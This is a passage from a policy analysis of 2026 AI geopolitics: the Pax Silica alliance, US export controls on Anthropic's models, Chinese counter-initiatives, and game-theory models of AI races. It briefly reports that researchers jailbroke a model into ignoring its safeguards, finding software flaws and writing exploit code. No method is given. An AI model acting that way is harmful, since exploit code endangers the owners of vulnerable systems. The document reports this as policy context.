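India joined in February 2026, on the last day of an international AI summit it was hosting. Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, found the speed surprising because India had not taken part in the launch two months earlier. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy. He and Helberg were probably making the same offer in different words. A country could run American models on American chips in its own data centres and call the result autonomy, but it would still depend on Washington for new models and chips.

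### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic considered its model Mythos too dangerous for general release because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a preview version to use for defence, through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. Foreign diplomats complained that the programme had at first admitted only Americans, according to *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026). Kerry, a fellow at Brookings, was acting commerce secretary under President Obama.

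Anthropic then opened the programme to allies, announcing on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in 15 countries would get access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* names seven of the countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. All but India are usual candidates for an allied AI pole.

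Ten days later the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the Mythos preview to organisations in 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both new models |
| 26 June | Some American organisations regain Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners |
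| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it. The order did not apply to older models, so the foreign organisations that had just gained access to the Mythos preview should have been able to keep it.

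The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

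Anthropic repeated the test on weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that they could do the same. If that is right, the order denied allies a capability they could already get from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others could check the result.

The administration was already quarrelling with Anthropic, which had refused to remove protections from its technology. Trump had called the company "woke" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. That quarrel may explain some of the severity, but it can't explain all of it, because officials soon asked a second company to hold back a model. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI complained that such limits kept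 the best tools from users and "global partners", as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. Thirteen days later OpenAI released the model broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after the company agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious use. He kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. None of the conditions concerned allies. Allied complaints may have helped shorten the episode, but Anthropic's American customers had also lost access, which gave the administration a more pressing reason to settle.

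American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still asking the government to let in its international partners. The original order had hurt Americans and foreigners alike, if only because Anthropic could not tell them apart. When officials could choose who regained access first, they chose Americans. The choice was defensible, since a government will usually protect its own power grid and banks before anyone else's, but an ally planning its cyber defences would have to expect the same next time.

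### How the allies took it

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. Politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for European AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch", a phrase Europeans had already used about American cloud services. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* found similar alarm in Britain and Canada, although many of the politicians avoided criticising the United States directly. Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, wrote for a Korean audience that allies now saw an urgent need for their own capabilities.

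Kerry compared the episode with Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, which he had dealt with in government. The White House at first treated those as a security matter and gave little thought to the damage abroad. Obama reassured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which implied that it might apply to everyone else. European customers began looking for other suppliers, and European courts later struck down two data-transfer agreements with the United States. Kerry expects the Anthropic order to do similar harm to American AI exports, which the administration says it wants to increase.

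The comparison also suggests that the consequences may be limited. American companies' share of the European cloud market kept growing for years after 2013 because their services were better or cheaper than the alternatives. Kerry counts about 135 publicly funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries as of 2026, but many must have started before June.

The cut-off shows that the US government will apply export controls to a finished AI model without warning and without exempting allies, though it was not a case of obstructing an allied pole. An allied laboratory with its own models would be safe from that measure but still exposed to controls on chips. It might also recruit more easily, because the order barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from their own company's newest work.

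### Helberg's essay and the EU's signature

On 23 June, while the controls were still in force, Helberg published an essay arguing against "digital sovereignty". The term is broader than the subject of Secretary Rubio's February cable, which was about laws on where companies keep data. Europeans also use it for having their own cloud providers and AI models, so the essay is closer than the cable to an American position on the idea behind an allied pole.

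Two days later the European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration on behalf of the EU at a summit in Washington. The Commission argued in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that international cooperation would "contribute to the EU's tech sovereignty". The Commission and Helberg were promoting the same document for nearly opposite reasons. Both could do so because the text is vague and, as the Commission confirmed, not legally binding.

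The EU was one of nine new parties that week, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). At the same event, 35 countries signed a looser AI Opportunity Statement. Helberg told the audience that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", thirteen days after his government had barred all of them from Fable 5. When asked about this, a State Department representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". Helberg did not respond to The National's questions about Anthropic, but he said Washington had been careful with its most advanced models so that friends and partners would not "get attacked or compromised in unintended ways".

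France was the main European sceptic. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), a Global Times article, repeated a Euronews report that the French saw the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Ding Chun, who directs a centre for European studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned in an interview with Tao that Europe could face American legal constraints on chips and AI equipment, and might have to buy more American products. Beijing had given Seoul much the same warning over Chip 4. Ding is an academic, not an official, but his argument fits the official praise for European independence.

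The EU joined the American group thirteen days after the cut-off began, even though the cut-off had made European leaders want independence more. The Commission had presumably been preparing to sign for some time, and refusing would not have brought the models back. European governments seem to have thought they could talk about building their own AI while staying on good terms with the supplier. Washington can reasonably expect to keep its allies even when it treats them badly, at least until they have an alternative.

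### WAICO and the letter to 35 countries

On 17 July China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai with 29 founding members. China had proposed it in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica began, so it was not a reply to the American group. In June the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, had said its purpose was to build consensus and an open, equal and "non-discriminatory" environment for AI. She added that AI should not be "owned by major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026).

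That principle seems to favour an allied AI pole, which would give smaller countries a frontier model of their own. Beijing has had little occasion to apply it to Europe. As of 23 October the EU had received no formal invitation to join WAICO, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026), a report on a small news site. Chinese diplomats may have approached individual governments informally, or may have assumed that the Europeans would refuse.

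Washington soon began to treat membership of both groups as a problem. On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the draft, in which officials warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and called signing the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment". They did not name China, but their message was that a country could not also belong to the Chinese framework.

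Kazakhstan had prompted the letter. It joined Pax Silica in June and then the Chinese framework, and is the only country known to have joined both. It has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, which gave Washington a practical reason to worry about its loyalty.

Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter, or whether officials would change it first. The State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The draft is good evidence of what some officials wanted in August, but it does not show that 35 governments received an ultimatum.

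An exclusivity rule is one of the signs of co-opting, though this one was aimed at China's group. It is hard to tell whether Washington would extend it to an allied pole. The declaration contains no such rule, and a laboratory run by Canada, France and Japan would not create the security problem that Kazakhstan did. But the reasoning in the draft is not specific to China. If membership is a commitment to build AI with the United States, officials could argue that a member breaks it by financing a competitor to American laboratories. They would have a much stronger case if the pole accepted Chinese money or used Chinese chips.

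### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a second Pax Silica text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared responsibility, according to a report by the Indian news agency PTI in Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

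Pax Silica had about 25 signatories by August, so fewer than half signed the new text on the day. Kazakhstan was not among them. Washington may not have asked every member.

The fullest account is *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese article on Phoenix Television's news portal, 凤凰网. The new declaration covers much more than chips. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials and know-how, and the components and equipment needed to make them. "Critical infrastructure" extends to ports, transport, energy and digital platforms. Five working groups will deal with pro-innovation policy, AI in important industries, supply-chain cooperation, a supply-chain security centre and the protection of technology. The members did not agree on a common list of controlled goods or on binding export restrictions against China.

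The wide scope worried the Europeans. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported three days before the signing that EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate. Without a precise definition of "sensitive technology", Washington could later press them to restrict almost anything. They had already faced a similar problem in January 2025, when the Biden administration proposed export rules that sorted countries into categories and gave some EU members less access to AI chips than others. The Trump administration withdrew the rules before they took full effect.

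The two sides also argued over terminology. The Trump administration prefers "Super Intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and wanted it in the declaration. The Commission feared that a new term would create legal uncertainty, because the EU's AI Act already defines artificial intelligence. Although the Europeans had not signed anything, they won a footnote in the final text explaining that for some participants the two terms mean the same thing.

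EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate only on 11 November, and it did not get permission to sign in time for the ceremony. Washington expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign later that week, but they appear not to have done so. Bureaucracy Times still counted nine partners on 3 December, and the count was also nine in two Chinese commentaries from late November. Any of these counts could refer to the original ceremony, so a quiet later signing is possible. A delay of a few weeks would be normal for the EU and need not mean that it had decided against the text.

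The day after the signing, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and rejected ideological lines and closed, exclusive "small circles". Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, took up the phrase. Its *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and lose the members' companies a large market. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the same newspaper a day earlier, had dismissed the declaration as a political pact.

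Beijing had responded to Chip 4 in much the same way four years earlier. It does not appear to have followed up with a trade measure this time either, and the signatories have not yet agreed to any restriction that would cost Chinese companies sales.

### Who is already in the American group

Most of the governments that could build an allied AI pole have joined Pax Silica, and four of them were founders.

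| Likely member of a pole | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Founder, December 2025 | Signed |
| Japan | Founder, December 2025 | Signed |
| South Korea | Founder, December 2025 | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Founder, December 2025 | Signed |
| European Union | Signed in June 2026 | Expected to sign; apparently had not by 3 December |
| Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden | Joined by June 2026 | Expected to sign; apparently had not by 3 December |
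| France | Not among the listed members | Did not sign at the ceremony |
| Canada | Guest at the launch, not a member | Did not sign at the ceremony |

France and Canada, the most notable absentees from Pax Silica, are home to Mistral and Cohere, two of the best-known AI developers outside the United States and China. France's public criticism suggests that it stayed out by choice. Canada's position is less clear, but Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* mentions critics who fault the initiative for "excluding" Canada and Mexico, which suggests that Washington did not invite them. Because neither France nor Canada is a member, both governments have less to lose in the initiative if they start a project of their own.

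The others have more to lose, but perhaps not much. Leaving a non-binding declaration carries no formal penalty, and so far members have mostly received the prospect of investment. Japan, South Korea and Australia also rely on American military protection, which matters far more to them than Pax Silica does. Membership gives Washington regular meetings where it can raise objections early, and working groups where officials from each country get used to dealing with American counterparts. That could help Washington draw members away from a pole before they had committed any money, though it could also help the members by giving them a place to meet each other.

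Pax Silica therefore looks like a way of co-opting allies before they form their own AI pole. Its main target is China, and there is no sign that its designers had an allied frontier laboratory in mind. But Helberg wanted American systems to be the default, argued against digital sovereignty and recruited the EU within the same six months. If an allied pole appeared now, Washington would already have a rival arrangement that the pole's members could stay in.

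### How much the allies had pooled

By December 2026 the allies had talked much more than they had built. Three developments that year fell far short of a pole, though they are sometimes taken as steps towards one.

The deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha is the closest in form to an allied AI pole, because it joins AI developers from two likely member countries. But it is a commercial arrangement, and the two companies together are far smaller than any leading American laboratory. In that respect, it resembles the early stage of the plan in *Airbus for AI*.

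The French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November. Its supporters want clear rules, quick progress on transparency and incident reporting, and rigorous testing standards. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would help governments check models built by others but would not give them a model of their own, and American companies could support it without losing business.

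On 3 December eight European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, announced in Paris that they would work together on AI. They estimated that their projects could be worth up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). That figure is an estimate of possible benefits, not a budget. The pact could still matter for an allied AI pole, because European AI developers have lacked large industrial customers. If Airbus and BMW bought from Mistral, it would have steady revenue without governments reserving contracts for it, and Washington would find it harder to complain about discrimination.

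The EU also plans to add computing power by building up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres. It expects to award the projects to companies in early 2027.

Neither Washington nor Beijing had much reason to respond to efforts this small. Helberg's essay was about sovereignty in general, and Ding's warning was about Europe joining an American group. The gigafactories may be a better test, because the companies that build them will probably have to order American processors, and the US government will then have to decide on what terms to allow the exports.

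## Would Washington and Beijing speed up, join or bargain over AI?

Airbus and Galileo had decades to mature, and their engineers could do most of the work without asking Washington. An allied AI pole would have neither advantage, so predicting reactions to it from these cases requires some adjustment.

### How AI differs from aircraft and navigation

The biggest difference from Airbus and Galileo is the need for American chips. Washington could have stopped GE from selling engines to Airbus but never did, and Galileo needed few American parts. A frontier AI project would need American-designed processors from the start. Until it had its own AI agents, it would also need American ones to do much of its coding. Leicht budgets $3 billion for foreign agents in the first 18 months, and notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models.

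The AI frontier also moves much faster than the frontier in aircraft or satellite navigation. Airbus took 33 years to deliver more aircraft than Boeing, and Galileo opened its first services 17 years after its approval. Leicht expects that reaching the AI frontier once would help for about three months. In an interview with Reed (2026), he estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. Washington litigated against Airbus for 15 years without stopping it, but it might be able to stop an AI project just by leaving an export licence application unanswered for a year.

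Capability is harder to observe in AI than in aircraft or satellite navigation. Anyone can count aircraft deliveries, and engineers could tell from Galileo's planned signals which frequencies it would use. But a laboratory can keep its best model unreleased for months, and public tests become uninformative once most models pass them. Orders for chips and electricity are easier to see, so Washington would learn how ambitious an allied project was well before it learned how good the models were. It could therefore overreact to a failing project or respond too late to a successful one. An agreement would also be harder to check, because a receiver can confirm that Galileo broadcasts on the agreed frequencies, but no comparable instrument can measure what an unreleased model can do.

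Security agencies would also worry about misuse. The Pentagon's main objection to Galileo concerned one signal, which engineers could move, but AI developers can't easily separate a model's ability to find software flaws from its general programming skill. That ability would be useful to anyone who stole the model. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that governments expecting AI to give a decisive military advantage will try to keep their best systems from spreading through third countries. Officials in both superpowers disagree about whether AI will give such an advantage, so each country's policy towards an allied project could change depending on which officials prevail.

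### Leicht's argument about pressure and chips

Leicht has probably published the most detailed prediction of Washington's response. He expects Washington to apply pressure because an allied frontier model would be outside American control. In the Reed interview, he asked why officials who thought Fable too dangerous for the open market would export chips to Europeans who wanted to build their own version.

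Washington could also put pressure on the allies outside AI. Leicht mentions tariffs on unrelated goods, cuts in intelligence cooperation and pressure over Ukraine. He thinks no AI policy, however clever, can protect against these, and that the allies would need more geopolitical strength. Washington could also make offers to individual members. In his example, Britain might receive large American data centres and a broad exemption from export controls in return for leaving or staying out. He therefore proposes that members commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure at the start, in a form they could not take back if they left.

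Chip sales are the weak point because Washington could easily stop them. It already has the legal powers, the supply depends on one American company, and that company has enough American customers to replace the lost sales.

The United States could refuse chips to allies while selling some to China, for two reasons. Leicht explains that officials fear a ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, a concern that applies much less to Europe. The other reason is Nvidia's lobbying, which could also help the allies because Nvidia wants many customers so that it doesn't depend on a few. Such controls can be relaxed, as Brookings shows with the licence requirement that Washington introduced in 2025 for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then reversed.

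Since Nvidia's influence might fade, Leicht also proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped chip sales, the members would restrict exports that American AI companies need. The most important are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features on advanced chips and which only ASML makes. The members could also withhold raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Nvidia would then face supply shortages as well as lost sales, giving it a strong reason to lobby against the ban. The members would be asking only for sales to continue.

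The last step in Leicht's argument assumes that American officials would believe themselves far ahead, and would rather tolerate a project they dismissed than endanger their own chip supply. An example with invented numbers shows how this might work. Suppose officials give the project a 5% chance of reaching parity, count the harm from parity as 100, and expect a chip ban to end the project. The ban would then prevent an expected harm of 5. If they also see a 20% chance of allied retaliation that would do them a harm of 50, the ban carries an expected harm of 10, so they leave the project alone. Once a good first model raises the chance of parity to 30%, the ban would prevent an expected harm of 30, and they impose it. On this reasoning, the threat of retaliation protects the project least when it is about to succeed. Leicht acknowledges the problem, and expects that intelligence agencies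 might then press for a ban.

Some evidence suggests that American officials dismiss such projects. On 14 July 2026 Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of war for policy, called a collective strategy of middle powers a "distraction", according to NDTV's *Why A Post By A Senior US Defence Official About 'Allies'*. He was writing about defence, with Canada as his immediate target, and said his department was "not concerned that this is a serious possibility". Hioe (2026), in the magazine New Bloom, doubts that Colby was unconcerned, because he spent so many words refuting the idea. Colby coupled his dismissal with an implied threat, calling access to the American defence industry "a privilege, not a right", according to The Strategist's *A critique of middle power strategy shows why we need it*.

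The coercion shield also has a timing problem, because a chip ban would stop the project's new data centres within months, while a ban on EUV machines would mainly affect factories that chipmakers had not yet equipped. Existing machines would keep running as long as their owners could get parts and service. Withholding memory would hurt sooner, since advanced AI processors need large amounts of fast memory and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, but Leicht doubts that South Korea would reliably join. ASML also builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so the Dutch could not count on producing the machines during a long dispute. Marks is right in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* that both superpowers rely on supplies from middle powers, but that gives the middle powers a credible threat only if they can endure the dispute longer than Washington can.

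### More hopeful views

Brookings agrees that Washington would probably react, but advises against using lithography and memory to apply pressure because that would invite a confrontation. It recommends that the members present their effort as strengthening supply chains, stockpile processors, buy from several suppliers and make their software portable between data centres. Mutual dependence would then encourage restraint without threats.

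Brookings and Leicht disagree partly because they want to protect different things. Brookings is concerned with industrial AI, whereas a frontier laboratory is more likely to need a deterrent. The members might not have to announce that deterrent, since American officials already know who makes EUV machines. The advice to stockpile processors suits both plans, because Washington can't easily take back those already running in a European data centre.

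Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a partnership could gain influence without leading the frontier, because capable models would strengthen its members' negotiating power and help prevent the United States or China from setting the rules alone. They cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus as precedents. But CERN did not compete with American companies, and Airbus spent most of its history in a subsidy dispute with Washington. Their memo also says very little about retaliation. They predict that security agencies will press to stop the release of powerful open models, yet they assume chips will remain available, which is a little surprising.

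The companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, cites the Trillion Parameter Consortium as evidence that cooperation "need not be antagonistic toward dominant powers". This group of supercomputing centres and laboratories, some of them American, works on very large models for science and engineering. It shows that governments tolerate pooled research when their own institutions take part, but they may be less tolerant of a competitor to their leading companies.

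The predictions may also depend on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes four scenarios based on the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open models. In "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has both the motive and the means to restrict access, and does so more aggressively as models gain cyber and military capabilities.

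Members would need an allied pole most in Chokepoint World, where Washington would also have the most reason to stop it. If the gap stayed small, Washington would have less to protect and would probably resist less, but members would also have less use for the pole, because they could use open models, many of them Chinese, and would find the expense harder to justify. Winter-Levy and co-authors find that controlling part of the supply chain helps in almost every scenario, which supports Leicht's interest in ASML even if the members never build a laboratory.

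### Would another competitor speed up the race?

Boeing sped up at least once in response to Airbus, but Washington did not, and Galileo had little effect on the schedule of GPS upgrades. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model that helps show when AI might differ from these cases.

Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a safety effort, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

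Suppose all the teams know each other's capability, enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 4.0 and its only rival's is 3.6. If the rival takes no precautions, it scores 3.6, so the leader can give up almost 0.4 points for safety and still win, which leaves about a 60% chance of disaster. An entrant at 2.5 changes nothing, because it can't reach the leader's score even with no precautions. An entrant at 3.8 halves the leader's margin to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to about 80%.

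When capabilities are public, the leader's safety effort equals its margin divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5 and a margin of 0.4, the leader's effort is 0.8. To win, the rival would have to cut its own effort to just under 0.4, which would give it an expected value of about 0.4. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), so the rival gains nothing by racing.

This matters for an allied pole because its members would presumably mind an American success less than China would. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but mention different levels as a possible refinement. Suppose the entrant at 3.8 has an enmity of 0.5 and the rival at 3.6 still has an enmity of 1. If the same reasoning applies to each competitor separately, the leader can keep its safety effort at 0.4, so the allied entrant adds no danger even though it is closer to the leader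 than the old rival is. If the allies came to distrust Washington completely, the effort would fall to 0.2.

The example also works only if the teams know each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, a leader with a capability of 4.0 takes full precautions whether it faces one competitor or two. The average chances of disaster below come from the paper's formulas, with enmity set at 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 4.

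| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 8% | 11% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 32% |

A third team adds danger on average, but much less than the entrant at 3.8 does, because most entrants are further from the top. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. The leading laboratories could probably ignore most of them.

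In the model, each team's capabilities are fixed, so a team can go faster only by taking fewer precautions. It cannot raise its budget, deny chips to a competitor or join another team. The race also has a single finish and one winner. The results therefore apply more to how cautious teams are than to how much they spend, and a superpower could respond to an allied pole by spending more without becoming less careful.

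*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms racing to advance a technology. Each earns more by being ahead, but progress at the frontier brings a growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 5% and carry a 3% chance of disaster. Continuing is worthwhile, but it would not be if the two figures were reversed. Once the risk outweighs the gain, each firm would stop if the other did. Neither goes past that point if each can see immediately when the other stops, but if the news arrives too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to states, and that the argument for visible stopping extends to more than two competitors.

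This result is compatible with the 2013 finding that information increases danger, because the two papers deal with different kinds of information. Knowing that a competitor is close makes a leader less careful, while seeing a competitor stop makes it safer to stop too. An allied pole might therefore reduce the danger by letting outsiders verify its pauses while keeping its unreleased models' capabilities private. That would be hard to arrange, because inspectors who can confirm a pause may also learn how capable the models are.

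An allied pole might be more tempted than the United States or China to neglect safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices, as did the opponent's behaviour and early momentum. That fear may also affect an allied laboratory, which would start behind and could stay there for years, although pairs of volunteers are a poor substitute for governments.

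There is little reason to expect Leicht's project to speed up American spending. The largest American companies already plan to spend several times as much each year as the project would, and they are short of chips and power. The project could even slow them slightly, because the allies would buy 3 million chips from Nvidia, whose supply is limited. Chinese developers are mainly trying to catch up with the Americans, so a third competitor behind them would give them little new reason to hurry.

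Politicians and companies could still use the project to justify spending they already wanted. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the United States and China were not really racing, and that private American groups used talk of a race to attract resources and justify less regulation. Such talk can have real effects because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, racing makes opponents more likely to race.

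### Would either superpower join?

Washington would join only if the pole offered something that American laboratories could not provide. Abecassis and colleagues hope it would specialise in reliable AI for industries that need control over their tools. But if that market proved valuable, American companies could copy the methods or hire the researchers. Washington would also have to accept rules written by others, as it did when it joined Military Mobility.

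Sharing secrets would be another obstacle to American membership. American security agencies would have to trust every member to protect a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned and let anyone with enough computing power run it. If the best American models were ahead, Washington would gain little from taking that risk. American chipmakers and cloud companies could still become enthusiastic suppliers to the pole, and perhaps investors in it, without their government joining.

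Beijing has a better record of joining, since it bought aircraft from Airbus and put money into Galileo. But Chinese developers already compete in AI, and the allied pole's members would probably refuse to let China in.

Beijing would probably most want lithography equipment from the members, because the Dutch government doesn't let ASML sell EUV machines to China. A Chinese offer of money, minerals or processors for those machines could be tempting if Washington had already cut off the project. Accepting it would confirm the worst American suspicions and make any later agreement with Washington much harder. The members would more likely use such an offer to get better terms from Washington, but that would still be dangerous.

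### Would either superpower bargain?

One reason to expect Washington to bargain is that it needs its allies. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the United States needs middle powers to beat China, and advises them to secure continued access to frontier AI in return for their help. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls middle powers crucial partners and suppliers, and warns that the United States has a narrow and probably shrinking opportunity to shape how AI spreads.

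But Washington needs Dutch machines and Korean memory, which it can get through separate deals with each government. A joint project adds to its members' bargaining power only if they refuse those deals. Italy declined to break with its partners over Galileo, which is encouraging, though it was not risking its supply of an essential technology. *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good* (Dye, 2026) argues that middle powers lack the shared ideas to hold a deep coalition together. This objection is stronger against a coalition that includes India, Brazil and South Africa than against one made up of Europe, Canada and Australia.

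Washington would also need to believe that it would lose more by stopping the project than by accepting it. Its negotiations over Galileo became serious only after European governments had committed money, when obstruction had little chance of working. An AI project would still need American chips after its members had paid for the buildings, so a funding commitment would protect it less from obstruction. The members would have a stronger position once they had installed enough chips to finish training a competitive model.

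Lasting terms would also be hard to find. The two sides could plausibly agree on security for model weights, tests before release, limits on sales to China and access for American companies to public contracts. But a limit on AI capabilities could be obsolete within months, while a satellite's frequencies can stay the same for decades. An agreement would need regular revision, which would reopen the bargaining each time.

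Leicht doubts that any ally can rely on the current American executive, which he describes as volatile and focused on immediate effects. The history of the Airbus subsidy dispute is more reassuring, because the 1992 agreement lasted 12 years and the 2021 truce survived a change of president. But it may be a poor guide to a dispute in which intelligence agencies have a veto.

Washington might prefer a bargain in which the allies drop the laboratory and integrate their industries with American AI companies. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects to Leicht's later proposals of this kind because she thinks they would increase Europe's dependence. Leicht argues that supplying things the Americans need would create mutual dependence. The outcome would probably depend on how easily each side could replace the other. A factory that has rebuilt its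 production around a single American model has much less bargaining power than one that can switch between several models.

Beijing could offer the members mineral supplies and access to its market in return for openness to Chinese models. The members might struggle to keep such a deal, because American licence conditions could limit what they shared and security laws could exclude Chinese products. China might therefore find it more useful to negotiate with Washington.

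*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a researchers' draft that neither the United States nor China has adopted, describes a possible deal between them. The two countries would lead a coalition to stop anyone, including third countries, from advancing towards superintelligence. They would be the first members of its executive council and could admit other states with significant power over AI development. Under such an agreement, the superpowers could decide the future of an allied pole without its members taking part. That possibility is also one of the better arguments for building a pole, since a coalition with a strong laboratory and essential equipment would have a better claim to a seat on the council.

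### One project in four stages

Suppose the EU, Canada and Australia announced a frontier laboratory in mid-2027 and invited Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom to join later. Leicht expects a first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening. If things went well, the laboratory might catch up with the frontier about two years after the launch, in mid-2029. That timeline looks optimistic for Europe. In 2025 Abecassis and colleagues expected five AI gigafactories by 2027, but Brookings now reports that the first should open around mid-2028.

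After the announcement, Washington would probably belittle the project, as Colby's remarks did before, and make better offers to hesitant members. Those offers could take the form of a coalition like the American-led one proposed at the G7, which Constantin says Canada supported. Officials could also use Pax Silica against the project by citing the objection to "duplicative initiatives" in the State Department's draft letter, which Brookings quotes.

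Some governments would have defensible reasons to accept an American offer. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches, three of which do not require a joint project: aligning with a superpower, specialising in part of the supply chain and using a mixture of suppliers. Beijing would probably praise the members' independence, as it has praised Europe's for years, and approach whichever member most needs Chinese trade. The signs to watch for are Washington guaranteeing access to models for a government that stays out, and Beijing offering one member a trade deal that officials link to the laboratory.

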